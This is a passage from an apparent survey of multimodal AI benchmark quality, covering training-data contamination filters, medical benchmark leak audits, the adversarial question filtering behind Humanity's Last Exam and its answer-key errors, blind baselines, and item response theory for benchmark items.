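The other approach is to look for the test items in the training data. This avoids guessing from a model's behaviour whether they leaked, but it requires access to the data and a rule for what counts as a match.

*20/20 Vision Language Models* counts a training example as a leak only if both its picture and its text match a test item, for the reasons given in the first section.

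For pictures, software converts each image into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Two pictures match if their similarity is at least 0.95, where 1 means identical. For text, the software joins the question to its answer and splits the result into overlapping four-word sequences. With $N(e)$ as the sequences in the test item and $N(t)$ as those in the training example, the text score is

$$C = \frac{|N(e)\cap N(t)|}{|N(e)|},$$

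and the texts match if $C$ is at least 0.8. The score is a share of the test item's sequences, not of the training example's, because the training example may bury the question in a long worked solution. Joining the question to the answer creates sequences that run from one into the other, such as "the battery deliver 6", and these are far more distinctive than the words of a stock question.

Suppose the circuit question and its answer contain 20 four-word sequences, and a scanned solution page repeats 18 of them beside the same diagram. The text score is 0.9, and the filter removes the page. If the question is reworded so that only two sequences remain, the score drops to 0.1 and the page stays. Training on examples like this reworded one took Qwen2-VL-7B to 98% on MMStar. A training set can therefore pass a filter based on shared wording and still contain everything a model needs to learn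 the answers.

Some benchmarks, such as those that ask a model to locate an object, have almost no usable text. For these, the filter compares only the images and requires a similarity of at least 0.995.

The table shows how many examples the filter removed from every million in the training data:

| Benchmark matched | Removed per million |
|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 710 |
| MathVista | 640 |
| OCR-VQA | 250 |
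| OCRBench v2 | 110 |
| DocVQA | 80 |
| All the rest | 240 |
| All 62 evaluations, counting each example once | 1,900 |

These small numbers don't show how much of each benchmark leaked. The starting collection has about ten million examples, so roughly 6,400 of them would have matched MathVista. Those matches could be copies of just a few MathVista items, or they could be spread across thousands. The share of test items with at least one match would be more useful, but the paper's table doesn't include it.

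### Chest X-rays that look alike

Medical benchmarks are an obvious place to look for leaks, because developers often train on open-access papers, which contain huge numbers of scans. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) compared the images in three benchmarks with 1.85 million figures from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. They flagged a test image if it was more similar to a published figure than 99% of the published figures are to their closest match among the others.

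One image-comparison model flagged 19.8% of the images in SLAKE, a benchmark of X-rays and other scans, and a stricter model flagged 4.2%. For VQA-RAD, another radiology set, the figures were 4.9% and 0.9%. For PathVQA, whose images come from pathology textbooks, both were close to zero.

Only 20 SLAKE images were flagged, because the test set has fewer than 100 distinct images. All 20 were then inspected, and at most one was a true duplicate. The rest showed the same part of the body from the same angle in a different patient, and chest X-rays of different patients look much alike. The models also did not assign noticeably higher probability to the right answers for flagged images than for the others. An automatic search alone would have put the leaked share of the benchmark at a fifth, mostly because of false positives.

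Xu and colleagues also ran three checks on the models. One tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in a random order, as it may if it trained on the published file. Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed this pattern on SLAKE, but two general models with no known medical training didn't, which makes this the best evidence of a leak among the three benchmarks.

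Both LLaVA-OneVision and BLIP-2, one of the two general models, showed the pattern on PathVQA. PathVQA's file appears to group questions by the textbook slide they came from, and that grouping alone could produce the pattern. The source of the questions affected the detector here, and without the BLIP-2 result the researchers would have attributed the pattern to LLaVA-OneVision.

On a public copy of a fourth benchmark, OmniMedVQA, all five models they tested showed the pattern and BLIP-2 didn't. The authors recommend treating that copy as contaminated, but their own control weakens the case a little. They also sorted the questions by answer length, an order that should trigger the test even without a leak. It did for the five models but not for BLIP-2, so BLIP-2 may be insensitive to the test on this benchmark.

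The other two checks look for questions that a model finds suspiciously easy. On SLAKE, the 25 easiest questions were the same for LLaVA-OneVision and the chest X-ray model CheXagent. The authors took this as a sign of shared training data, but withdrew the claim after BLIP-2 produced the same 25. Most of these questions have very short answers, such as yes or no, that are easy to predict without having seen the test. The authors advise against using either check without an outside model for comparison.

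### Does leakage depend on the item source?

No published study seems to compare leakage by item source while holding everything else fixed. The medical audit comes closest. It found 4.2% leakage for SLAKE and almost none for PathVQA's textbook images, but it searched journal figures, and a search of scanned textbooks might well have given the opposite result. The subjects also differ, and tissue slides vary more than chest X-rays do.

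According to *20/20 Vision Language Models*, most of the removed examples matched benchmarks that share image sources with common training sets. MathVista, which ranks near the top for overlap, draws on 31 datasets, and the training collection also combines many open datasets. Items taken from earlier datasets may therefore be the most likely to appear in multimodal training data. The benchmarks differ in size, though, so a larger one can match more examples even if a smaller share of it has leaked.

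A fairer comparison needs a single benchmark that labels the source of every item, as MathVerse does. Researchers could search an open training collection for MathVerse's plane geometry problems, using a method that recognises reworded questions. They could then compare the share of website problems they find with the share of problems from earlier datasets. The two groups wouldn't need to be equally hard, as they would in a comparison by exam date.

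## Questions written from scratch to defeat current models

A newly written question has no copies online for a model to memorise, at least until it is published, but it may still be easy. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and ZeroBench, two benchmarks from early 2025, therefore tested their questions on leading models and rejected any the models could answer. This filtering keeps a benchmark from being saturated at release, but it also means that the launch scores partly reflect which questions were rejected.

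### 70,000 attempts

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI organised HLE to test expert knowledge across more than a hundred subjects. They first described it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). With a consortium of contributors, they published a later version in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). According to the *Nature* paper, the questions came from nearly 1,000 people across 50 countries, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

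The organisers asked for original questions, each with a worked solution and one short answer that experts would accept and nobody could quickly find online. One question was how many paired tendons a small oval bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.

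Before submitting a question, contributors had to test it on several leading models. They tested questions with pictures on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question passed if the models couldn't solve it or, for multiple-choice questions, if they did worse on average than random guessing. When a model got the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged contributors to change the question, for example by adding answer options.

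The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Roughly four in five attempts failed, even though the contributors were experts with a financial reason to write questions the models couldn't answer. Some of those attempts were probably earlier versions of questions that later passed. Still, the failure rate is good evidence that writing a question from scratch doesn't by itself make it hard for a model.

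Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews, and contributors refined their questions in response. This left 6,000 candidates, from which organisers and trained experts chose the final questions. The public set now has 2,500 questions, and the organisers hold back others to check whether developers have fitted their models to the public ones. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page, in April 2025 the team removed errors that the public had reported, as well as questions that were easy to look up. The team found those questions by checking which ones a model could answer with a search tool but not without one.

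ZeroBench, from Roberts, Taesiri and colleagues, is much smaller, and all its questions are about pictures. It has 100 handmade main questions and 334 easier sub-questions. The team dropped main questions that models answered correctly, and all 20 models in the launch study scored zero on the rest.

### Failing once and failing always

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 1,000 candidate questions, and every try is independent. The benchmark's creators run the model once and keep the roughly 500 questions it gets wrong. It scores zero on those questions, but would solve about 250 of them on a second try. The model failed the kept questions by chance, since they are no harder than the rejected ones.

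An equally good model that was not used in the filter would score about 50% on its first attempt. Anyone who compared that score with the filter model's recorded zero would wrongly conclude that the second model was much better.

Real questions vary in difficulty, so a filter also does some of what its designers want. Let $p_i$ be the model's chance of solving question $i$. If the creators keep the questions it fails once, its expected score on a second try is

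$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}.$$

Suppose the model solves 400 of the 1,000 candidate questions 90% of the time and the other 600 only 10% of the time, for an average score of 42%. The filter keeps the questions the model fails on its first try, which are about 40 of the easy ones and 540 of the hard ones. On a second try the model solves about 36 and 54 of these, for a score of 15.5%. This is lower than 42% because most of the remaining questions are ones the model rarely solves. It is higher than the first-try score of zero only because the model's answers vary by chance from one try to the next.

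HLE's published launch scores come from running the models again on the finished set. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. If every question had been a coin flip for these models, they would have scored about 50%, so most of HLE was beyond them. The *Nature* paper says the low scores are "partially by design" and warns against reading small changes close to zero as progress.

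A model that helped to filter the questions may still be at a disadvantage against one that didn't, because the filter favoured questions it was particularly weak on. In the launch results, DeepSeek R1, which came out after the filtering, scored 8.5% on the questions without pictures, about the same as o1's 8.0% on the whole set. The disadvantage was therefore probably small for o1, although this is a rough check based on only one pair of models.

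A model used to filter ZeroBench's questions is guaranteed to score zero if it repeats its earlier answers. A zero from any other model is evidence that the questions are hard for it, because a model with an average 3% chance of answering each question correctly would get all 100 wrong only about 5% of the time.

### Why the filter rules out a comparison with textbooks

A textbook collection with the same mix as the 1,000 candidates above would have 400 easy questions and 600 hard ones. The model would score 42% on the textbook questions and 15.5% on the filtered new ones. The filter creates this gap, because the two sets were equally difficult before it was applied.

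The same problem affects comparisons between HLE and MMMU. GPT-4o scored 69.1% on MMMU's validation set and 2.7% on HLE, but nobody can say how much of that difference comes from the subject matter, the shortage of answer options, the work of expert authors or the filter. A fair test would put textbook questions through HLE's filter, or score models on the candidate questions that HLE's contributors wrote before any filtering. The second test should be possible in principle because the organisers logged the attempts, but they would have to run the models again, since each logged failure may have been due to chance.

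MMMU-Pro's text-only filter doesn't help here, because it removes a different kind of question.

### From 8% to 60%

Scores on HLE rose quickly after its launch. GPT-5 scored 25.3%, and according to the University of Sydney (2026), Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 38.3% by January 2026. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam — which its creators say is the toughest* (2026) reported 48.4% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February.

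Scale Labs now lists results for a version called Humanity's Last Exam (Diamond). The best score is 60.6%, and Gemini 4 Argon is third with 53.2%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because Diamond seems to have fewer questions, and the choice of questions may have raised or lowered the scores. The margins of error are about 3 points, compared with 1.7 for GPT-5 on the 2,500 questions, which implies that Diamond has about 1,000 questions if Scale calculates both margins the same way.

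Luck can't explain all of the rise in scores since launch, because the second run showed that it adds little. But the questions and answers have been public since early 2025 and, unlike the exam and competition sets that researchers renew each year or month, they don't change, so later models may have trained on them. As with CharXiv, comparing scores on the public and private questions would be a good check, since both sets went through the same filter.

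### The questions with pictures

About 14% of HLE's 2,500 questions, or 350, include a picture. Most published scores cover either all the questions or only those without pictures, and Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* says people often confuse the two kinds of score.

When both scores are available for a model, they imply a score for the picture questions:

$$S_{\text{picture}} = \frac{S_{\text{all}} - 0.86\,S_{\text{text}}}{0.14}.$$

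Gemini 3 Pro scored 38.3% on the full set. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured its score on the questions without pictures at 40.4%. Together, these scores imply about 25% on the picture questions. This estimate is uncertain because the two scores come from different teams and runs, and a one-point change in either would shift it by 6 or 7 points. The picture questions are probably harder for Gemini 3 Pro, but measuring the gap would require separate scores from a single run.

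Some picture questions can be answered without the picture. One in HLE shows a Roman tombstone inscription in Palmyrene, an ancient script, and asks for a translation. The question also gives the inscription in Latin letters, so someone who knows the language could translate it without looking at the stone. HLE's filter wouldn't catch this, because it tests whether models can answer a question, not which part of it they use. The question is hard because few people, and at the time few models, could read Palmyrene.

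### How a filter collects wrong answers

A question with a wrong answer in its key will usually defeat a strong model, because the correct answer is marked wrong. Better models give the correct answer more reliably, so they lose the point more often.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and models always fail those. They solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, which leaves 190. The filter keeps 240 questions in total, and 50 of them, or 21%, have wrong keys. The share of faulty questions has gone from 5% to 21% without anybody making another mistake. In general, if a share $e$ of the candidates have wrong keys and models solve a share $s$ of the sound ones, the share of wrong keys after the filter is

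$$\frac{e}{e+(1-e)(1-s)}.$$

If better models solved 90% of the sound questions, it would be 34%. Benchmark creators who use this method therefore need to check questions more carefully with each generation of models. Ambiguous wording gets through for the same reason, and so would a picture too blurred to read.

One of HLE's medical questions describes a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and asks where the damage is. The original answer key gave the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. Zhai and colleagues' reviewers corrected this to the midbrain, where the nerve starts. The filter would have counted a model's correct answer of "midbrain" as a failure and let the question through.

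HLE's expert reviewers were supposed to catch such mistakes, but they didn't have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than about five minutes, which is little time for a question meant to be at the limit of an expert's knowledge.

### Three audits

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published the audit *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/biology Answers are Likely Wrong*. It covered only questions without pictures. FutureHouse's agent searched the literature for evidence on each answer, and human experts reviewed some of the results. The audit found that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted the answer or its reasoning for 29% (±3.7 points) of the questions. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models fail. It also released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent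 of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

The organisers, Phan and colleagues, ran their own checks and added the results to their paper. They estimate that experts disagree with the answers to 15.4% of the public questions, and to about 18% in a subset on biology, chemistry and health. When experts consult each other less, the figure for that subset rises to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. They attribute most of the gap between their audit and FutureHouse's to method. This is plausible, because a paper that contradicts an answer may be wrong or may describe a slightly different case, and a second expert can often spot this. But even the organisers' lower figure is a high rate of disagreement for an answer key.

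The 15.4% figure is also hard to reconcile with Live Science's statement that human experts score around 90% in their own fields. If experts dispute that share of the answers, they should score at most about 85%, unless those who took the test had a sample with fewer disputed answers.

The third audit, *HLE-Verified*, comes from Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those tested on HLE. Experts checked all 2,500 questions, including the pictures, with help from models that tried each question eight times. They accepted 668 questions as they were, repaired 1,143 and couldn't settle the other 689. Many repairs changed only the worked solution, which has no effect on scores, so these figures don't mean that 73% of HLE is wrong. Among the questions that didn't pass the first check, the reviewers judged more than a third of the answers wrong in mathematics and biology, but mostly couldn't decide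 in engineering and the humanities.

The paper compares models' scores on questions without pictures before and after some were repaired, meaning that their wording or answer changed. The repairs raised Gemini 3 Pro's overall score by 7.8 points and its score on the repaired questions by 29.9, so the repaired questions must make up about 26% of the total. The other models' scores give a similar share. The last column uses that share to calculate scores on the unrepaired questions.

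| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | about 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | about 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | about 40% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | about 24% |

After the repairs, all four models did at least as well on the repaired questions as on the others, and Grok 4.1 did much better. HLE's filter would produce this result because it admitted sound questions only if they were hard, but could admit an easy question if its answer key was wrong.

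There are two other possible reasons. Some of the repairs came from model suggestions, so the new answers may lean towards those that models tend to produce, although experts made the final decisions. The "other" questions also include the 689 that the reviewers couldn't settle, and if many of those have wrong keys too, they lower the figures in the last column.

Wrong answer keys could also help detect memorisation. A model that works out the eye question should answer "midbrain", while one that has memorised the published key will answer "reticular formation". Counting how often newer models repeat errors like this one would be more informative than another overall score. The scores in the table can't be used to detect memorisation, because some of the repaired questions already had correct keys and only their wording changed.

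None of the three audits gives a separate error rate for questions with pictures. That rate might be higher, because a picture can also be wrong or unclear, and the filter would keep questions with such pictures.

### Labels for new and adapted questions

A benchmark could avoid some of these comparison problems by labeling its questions as new or adapted and putting both through the same checks. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) attached such labels to 162 questions in *MERRIN*, which require a model to search the web and combine text with images, video or audio. They wrote 120 from scratch and adapted 37 from SealQA, a text-only search benchmark, and 5 from ChartMuseum, a set of chart questions.

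They break down accuracy by the kind of reasoning and the role of the picture or video, but not by whether a question is new or adapted. Anyone with the models' answers and the question labels could calculate that breakdown, but the result would be imprecise. The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro with search and video tools, got 40.1% right. At that level, the difference in accuracy between the 120 new questions and the 42 adapted ones has a standard error of nearly 9 points, so only a gap of about 17 points or more could be distinguished from chance.

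The labels also separate old questions from new ones less cleanly than they seem to. The team built each adapted question by using an existing question and answer as one step and adding further evidence, so a model that had memorised the SealQA answer would still have to find the rest. Because these are search tasks, a gap in scores could come from how easily the search engine finds the right page. Without any search, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24.7%.

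MERRIN also filtered its questions: annotators tried each one on ChatGPT with web browsing, and revised or removed those it consistently got right. This rule lowers the model's score artificially, but less than keeping every question it fails once. If "consistently" meant three right answers out of three, a question that the model solves half the time would pass the filter seven times out of eight. But the filter could still hide a difference in difficulty between adapted and new questions. If adapted questions were easier to begin with, annotators would have removed or revised more of them, and those in the final set could be just as hard as the new ones. The share of each kind that failed the check would show this better than accuracy on the final set, but MERRIN reports only one rejection rate for all candidates, 39.5% in the first round of review.

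## Textbook, exam and template questions compared item by item

Few benchmarks label the source of each question as MERRIN does, so scores can rarely be split by source. Researchers can still test whether each item needs its picture and, if it doesn't, how a model can answer without it. The results differ between benchmarks made from templates and those made from teaching material.

### Training on four fifths of a test

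A blind score doesn't measure what a model could learn to answer from regularities in the test. Brown and colleagues, who trained LLaVA-Video-7B on new questions from VSI-Bench's templates, also devised a stress test to measure this before a benchmark is released.

They split a benchmark's questions at random into five parts. They train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and answers in four parts, then score it on the fifth. They do this five times, holding out a different part each time, so every question is scored by a copy of the model that never trained on it. They then compare the average score with the model's score before this training.

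Suppose a benchmark has 500 circuit questions, and the right answer is the largest number listed in 400 of them. If the questions are split into five parts, a model trained on four will learn to pick the largest number and will do well on the fifth without learning any physics. Its score before training wouldn't have revealed the problem.

The table covers five benchmarks. CV-Bench contains questions about counts, positions and distances in pictures, and VideoMME contains questions about videos. For multiple-choice questions, Qwen2-7B's score is the average probability it assigns to the right option. For VSI-Bench's numerical questions, Qwen2-7B gets partial credit for answers close to the correct value. The GPT-4o column shows ordinary accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

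| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, untrained | Qwen2-7B, trained on the other parts | Change | GPT-4o without pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0% |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8% |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | Not tested |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6% |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3% |

(The changes come from unrounded scores.)

The large gains were on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, the two benchmarks made from templates. The training made almost no difference on MMMU, which relies heavily on teaching material. Yet without the pictures, GPT-4o correctly answered more than half of MMMU's multiple-choice questions, even with refusals counted as wrong, while on CV-Bench it scored 44.8%, barely above the 41.8% expected from guessing.

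Brown and colleagues explain this contrast with two kinds of shortcut. A model can learn patterns in the test's own questions and answers from similar questions, or it can use knowledge from its earlier training, such as which farmers supported the Grange. They also found that a larger language model raises the blind score on MMMU but not on VSI-Bench. This fits the explanation, because larger language models generally know more, but general knowledge doesn't reveal how many chairs are in a particular room.

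The stress test can't separate knowledge from memorisation. If GPT-4o had memorised some MMMU questions from a homework forum, its blind score would be high, but Qwen2-7B would still gain nothing from training on the other questions. The 52.3% is therefore an upper limit on the share of questions GPT-4o could have answered from memory, and it doesn't show that GPT-4o relied on knowledge alone.

### Books, bookcases and dishwashers

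The template benchmarks have simple answer patterns. For example, the answer to VSI-Bench's counting questions is often "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the correct answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, while bookcases are correct in none of their 42. Books often lie on a table in the foreground, and bookcases usually stand against the far wall.

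VSI-Bench also has questions about the longest dimension of an object in centimetres. The dishwashers average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so "90" is nearly always a good answer. Ceiling lights vary much more, with an average of 71.8 cm and a standard deviation of 55.8 cm, so a model has to use the video. Brown and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the size questions, and it scored 61.4% on questions left out of its training, mostly by predicting the average size for each kind of object.

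The dishwasher example also shows that the two kinds of shortcut overlap. A model can learn the usual size of a dishwasher from other test questions or from a kitchen catalogue in its earlier training data. The stress test measures only how much the model improves after training on test questions, so it may miss a pattern that the model had already learned.

These patterns can arise without templates. If annotators wrote 500 questions by hand about how many chairs are in a room, most of the answers would still be small numbers. Templates make the problem worse by repeating the same question hundreds of times, which gives a model many examples to learn from. Two MMMU questions, by contrast, may have nothing in common except the format.

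### How much rests on the measure

On MMMU, the probability of the right option falls by 0.7 points after training, but the share of questions on which it is the model's top choice rises by 5.4 points. Both can happen when a wrong option loses more probability than the right one. For example, if training lowers the right option from 40% to 35% and a wrong one from 45% to 30%, the model now picks the right option even though its probability has fallen.

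Brown and colleagues note that 5.4 is about the same as the gain on MMStar, but the MMStar figure is a change in probability, and the two gains would not match on the same measure. Judged by accuracy, MMMU may contain some learnable patterns after all, or the training may have taught Qwen2-7B to answer in the right format. Format does matter on CV-Bench, where the untrained model often started its answer with a word instead of an option letter. Brown and colleagues gave it a random option in those cases, and counting them as wrong would have raised the gain from 13.1 to 18.4 points.

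The amount of training data differed too. VSI-Bench has 5,130 questions, so each copy of the model could learn from about 4,100 of them. MMMU's validation set has 847 multiple-choice questions, which leaves about 680 for training, or about 23 per subject. Repeating the VSI-Bench test with 680 training questions would show how much of the contrast comes from the amount of training data.

Brown and colleagues checked whether the VSI-Bench gain came from several questions sharing the same room. When they kept all the questions about a room in the same part, the gain was 17.0 points, almost unchanged.

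Even so, comparing two template benchmarks with a few others can't show that templates are the cause, because the subjects and pictures also differ. VSI-Bench allows a closer comparison because its 194 route-planning questions, the only ones not generated by rules, cover the same kind of indoor scene as the rest. The main results combine them with the other multiple-choice questions, but a separate gain for route planning would be easy to calculate. That estimate would be imprecise with so few questions, and planning a route is a different task from counting chairs.

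### Removing the predictable questions

A benchmark's designers can respond to a bad result by removing the most predictable questions. For VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues handwrote filters for each type of question, such as one that removes questions about objects close to the average size for their kind. The filters removed 2,768 questions, or 54% of the benchmark.

They then rescored the LLaVA-Video-7B model they had trained on template questions. Its score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it, though much of this decline is a selection effect.

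The vision-blind gap is more informative. It widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points after filtering, but averaged 12.4 when Brown and colleagues removed the same number of questions at random. So the gap widened because of which questions they removed, not how many. An automatic version of the filter, run separately on each question type, widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points.

The scores before and after filtering also imply that the model scored about 64 on the removed questions with the video and about 56 without it. The video raised its score by about 9 points on these questions, compared with 17 on the rest. The filters therefore discarded many questions on which the model did use the video. They also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy ones.

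The gap widened by more than 4 points for only two of the seven models tested, the two with the highest blind scores. That makes sense, because removing the patterns has little effect on the score of a model that never learned them.

On MMMU, Brown and colleagues removed the 100 questions on which training had helped Qwen2-7B most. The gap for another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range they found for removing 100 random questions. This test is weak because they removed only 11% of the questions, and because the same model's gap also barely changed on the filtered VSI-Bench.

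If MMMU's shortcuts come from knowledge, rebalancing the answers won't remove them. The designers would have to write questions whose answers depend on information shown only in the picture, such as a resistor's value.

### Difficulty and ability on one scale

All these comparisons use averages, which treat every question alike. Item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams, estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each test-taker together. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that model $i$ answers item $j$ correctly is

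$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination $a_j$ measures how sharply this chance rises with ability. If a model's ability is 2 units above an item's difficulty, its chance is 88% when $a_j = 1$ but only 60% when $a_j = 0.2$.

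Software estimates all three kinds of number from a table of right and wrong answers alone, without using the text of the questions. An item with a wrong answer key would tend to have low discrimination, because greater ability doesn't help a model match a wrong key. This makes the method useful for finding faulty items like those in Humanity's Last Exam.

The method needs many models to have answered the same items. For MMMU, AIMS's *MMMU_DEV_VAL* database has 253 models' answers to 1,050 questions. It doesn't include grades for individual answers, but anyone could add them using the public answer key. MMMU's source labels are again the missing data.

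### Separating the picture from the text

Standard item response theory gives each model a single ability score, which doesn't show whether the model used the picture to solve an item. In *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026) split ability and difficulty into parts. They gave 24 models each question in four forms: complete, without the text, without the picture, and with only the answer options.

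Let $v$ be 1 if the model gets the picture and 0 if it doesn't, and let $t$ be the same for the text. In the simpler of their two versions, ability and difficulty are

$$\theta_i = \theta_i^{\text{base}} + v\,\theta_i^{\text{image}} + t\,\theta_i^{\text{text}} + vt\,\theta_i^{\text{cross}},$$

$$b_j = b_j^{\text{base}} - v\,b_j^{\text{image}} - t\,b_j^{\text{text}} - vt\,b_j^{\text{cross}}.$$

The last term in each line counts only when the model has both the picture and the text. Uebayashi and colleagues call $b_j^{\text{cross}}$ "cross-modal difficulty", a confusing name because a high value makes the complete item easier. It measures how much having both helps, beyond what the picture and the text each contribute separately.

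The circuit question should have a high value, because only the picture gives the resistors and only the text gives the voltage. But the value will be low if most models use the 2 + 4 = 6 shortcut. The estimate describes how a particular group of models handles the item, so it can change if different models are tested.

Uebayashi and colleagues tested the method by adding artificial bad questions to MMMU, MathVista and SEED-Bench, a general test of image understanding. They made the bad questions by swapping in pictures or text from other questions. When they used M3IRT, the more detailed version of their method, to select a tenth of the MMMU mixture, 9% of the selected questions were artificial, compared with 31% for random selection. This result is useful, but a picture unrelated to its question is probably easier to detect than a textbook question whose wording gives away the answer.

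The ability estimates are harder to trust. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a text ability of 4.0 and a cross-modal ability of zero on MMMU, but a text ability of zero and a cross-modal ability of 2.0 on SEED-Bench. The benchmarks test different things, but an ability that falls to zero from one test to the next can't be a stable property of the model. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B has the highest total ability on MMMU, ahead of the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The method may be dividing a model's success between the separate abilities somewhat arbitrarily.

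Uebayashi and colleagues also had nine crowd workers answer 200 questions from each benchmark, with and without the picture or text. They checked whether items with high cross-modal values were also the ones where workers gained most from having both the picture and the text. The correlation was 0.35 on SEED-Bench, less than 0.1 on MMMU and about −0.15 on MathVista. They conclude that people and models combine pictures and text in different ways.

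For MathVista, a simpler explanation is that the workers weren't trying. They got only 23% of the complete questions right, and did better on average when part of the question was missing. The graduate students who took MMEvalPro got 92% of its original MathVista questions right. The workers' 41% on MMMU is less surprising, since few people can answer college questions in 30 subjects, but workers who score that low are a poor guide to what those questions require.

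### Human labels for 3,000 questions

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, collected more careful human labels for 1,000 questions from each of ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench. The three benchmarks have quite different sources. ScienceQA's questions come from school science material on IXL, an online practice site. A language model wrote most of SEED-Bench's questions from machine-made descriptions of pictures, and people then checked them.

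Three annotators first answered each complete question, and the team kept it if at least two were right. Five annotators then saw only the picture and options, and five saw only the question and options. If at least three in a group were right, the team counted that part as enough to answer the question. This gives four labels:

| Label | Picture and options enough? | Question and options enough? | Example |
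|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Yes | Yes | Capital of Wyoming, with Wyoming highlighted on a map |
| Textual-dominant | No | Yes | Colour of the sidewalk in a street scene |
| Visual-dominant | Yes | No | Type of shoes a man is wearing |
| Synergistic | No | No | Numbered point on a nerve-signal graph that marks the resting potential |

The first two rows matter most to anyone worried about blind scores, because people can answer those questions without the picture. The visual-dominant label doesn't mean that the question is flawed. The options in the shoe question, such as "black leather boots" and "white sneakers", reveal what it is about.

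Zhang and colleagues report that the mix of labels differs between the three benchmarks. We can't infer much about the sources from this, because the benchmarks also differ in subject and level. The first step kept only questions that most annotators could answer without looking anything up. This probably removed many of MMMU's specialist questions, so the remaining 1,000 don't represent the whole benchmark.

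Lucky guesses also affect the labels. If five people guess at random among four options, there is about a 10% chance that at least three will be right. With two options, the chance is 50%. A two-option question that really needs both its picture and its text would get the synergistic label only a quarter of the time, because both groups would have to fail.

Two of the paper's four ScienceQA examples have only two options. One asks whether a black rockfish or a sea otter contains matter that was once part of phytoplankton, according to a food web in the picture. The correct answer is the rockfish, and the question is labeled textual-dominant, supposedly because basic biology is enough to answer it. But sea otters eat clams and mussels, which feed on phytoplankton, so the text alone doesn't determine the answer. The annotators may have guessed correctly. Requiring four right answers out of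 five, or leaving out two-option questions, would make the labels more reliable.

### Predicting the labels from model answers

Zhang and colleagues used the labels to test several automatic methods. Their own method, SRCoD, first uses an item's content to estimate how much the picture and text reveal about the answer, separately and together. It then adjusts the estimate with a form of item response theory fitted to the answers of 14 models. The table shows how often each method chose the same label as the annotators.

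| Method | ScienceQA | MMMU | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.1% | 24.9% | 25.0% |
| Item content only | 46.4% | 26.5% | 30.9% |
| Direct comparison of models' accuracy | 35.3% | 50.3% | 38.8% |
| M3IRT | 57.0% | 48.6% | 61.8% |
| SRCoD | 60.7% | 54.8% | 68.5% |

SRCoD did best on all three benchmarks, but on MMMU it disagreed with the annotators on almost half of the questions. On MMMU, comparing how often the models were right with and without each part did slightly better than M3IRT, which takes far more work to fit.

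Even a perfect method can be expected to disagree with some of the labels, because the labels record whether people need the picture and the methods estimate whether models do. Annotators who haven't taken biochemistry may need a diagram that a language model can do without. Huang and colleagues found the same mismatch on MMEvalPro's MMMU items. A benchmark designer who wants to know whether a model will use the picture should give more weight to tests on models than to human labels.

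In one such test, Zhang and colleagues left all Qwen models out of the fitting and then tested them, and did the same with the Ministral family. On the ScienceQA and SEED-Bench questions that SRCoD had labelled synergistic, the left-out models scored 11 to 23 points higher with both parts than with the better single part. The labels therefore also apply to models that SRCoD hadn't used. The test didn't include MMMU, where agreement with people was lowest.

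### Five sources in one benchmark

*MME-Reasoning* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2025) would suit a comparison by source better because it combines several sources in a single test of logical reasoning. The team collected about 4,000 questions from textbooks, websites, logic books, the Chinese civil-service exam, puzzle-generating programs and their own designs. They kept 1,008 and added 180 from two older benchmarks, PuzzleVQA and MM-IQ.

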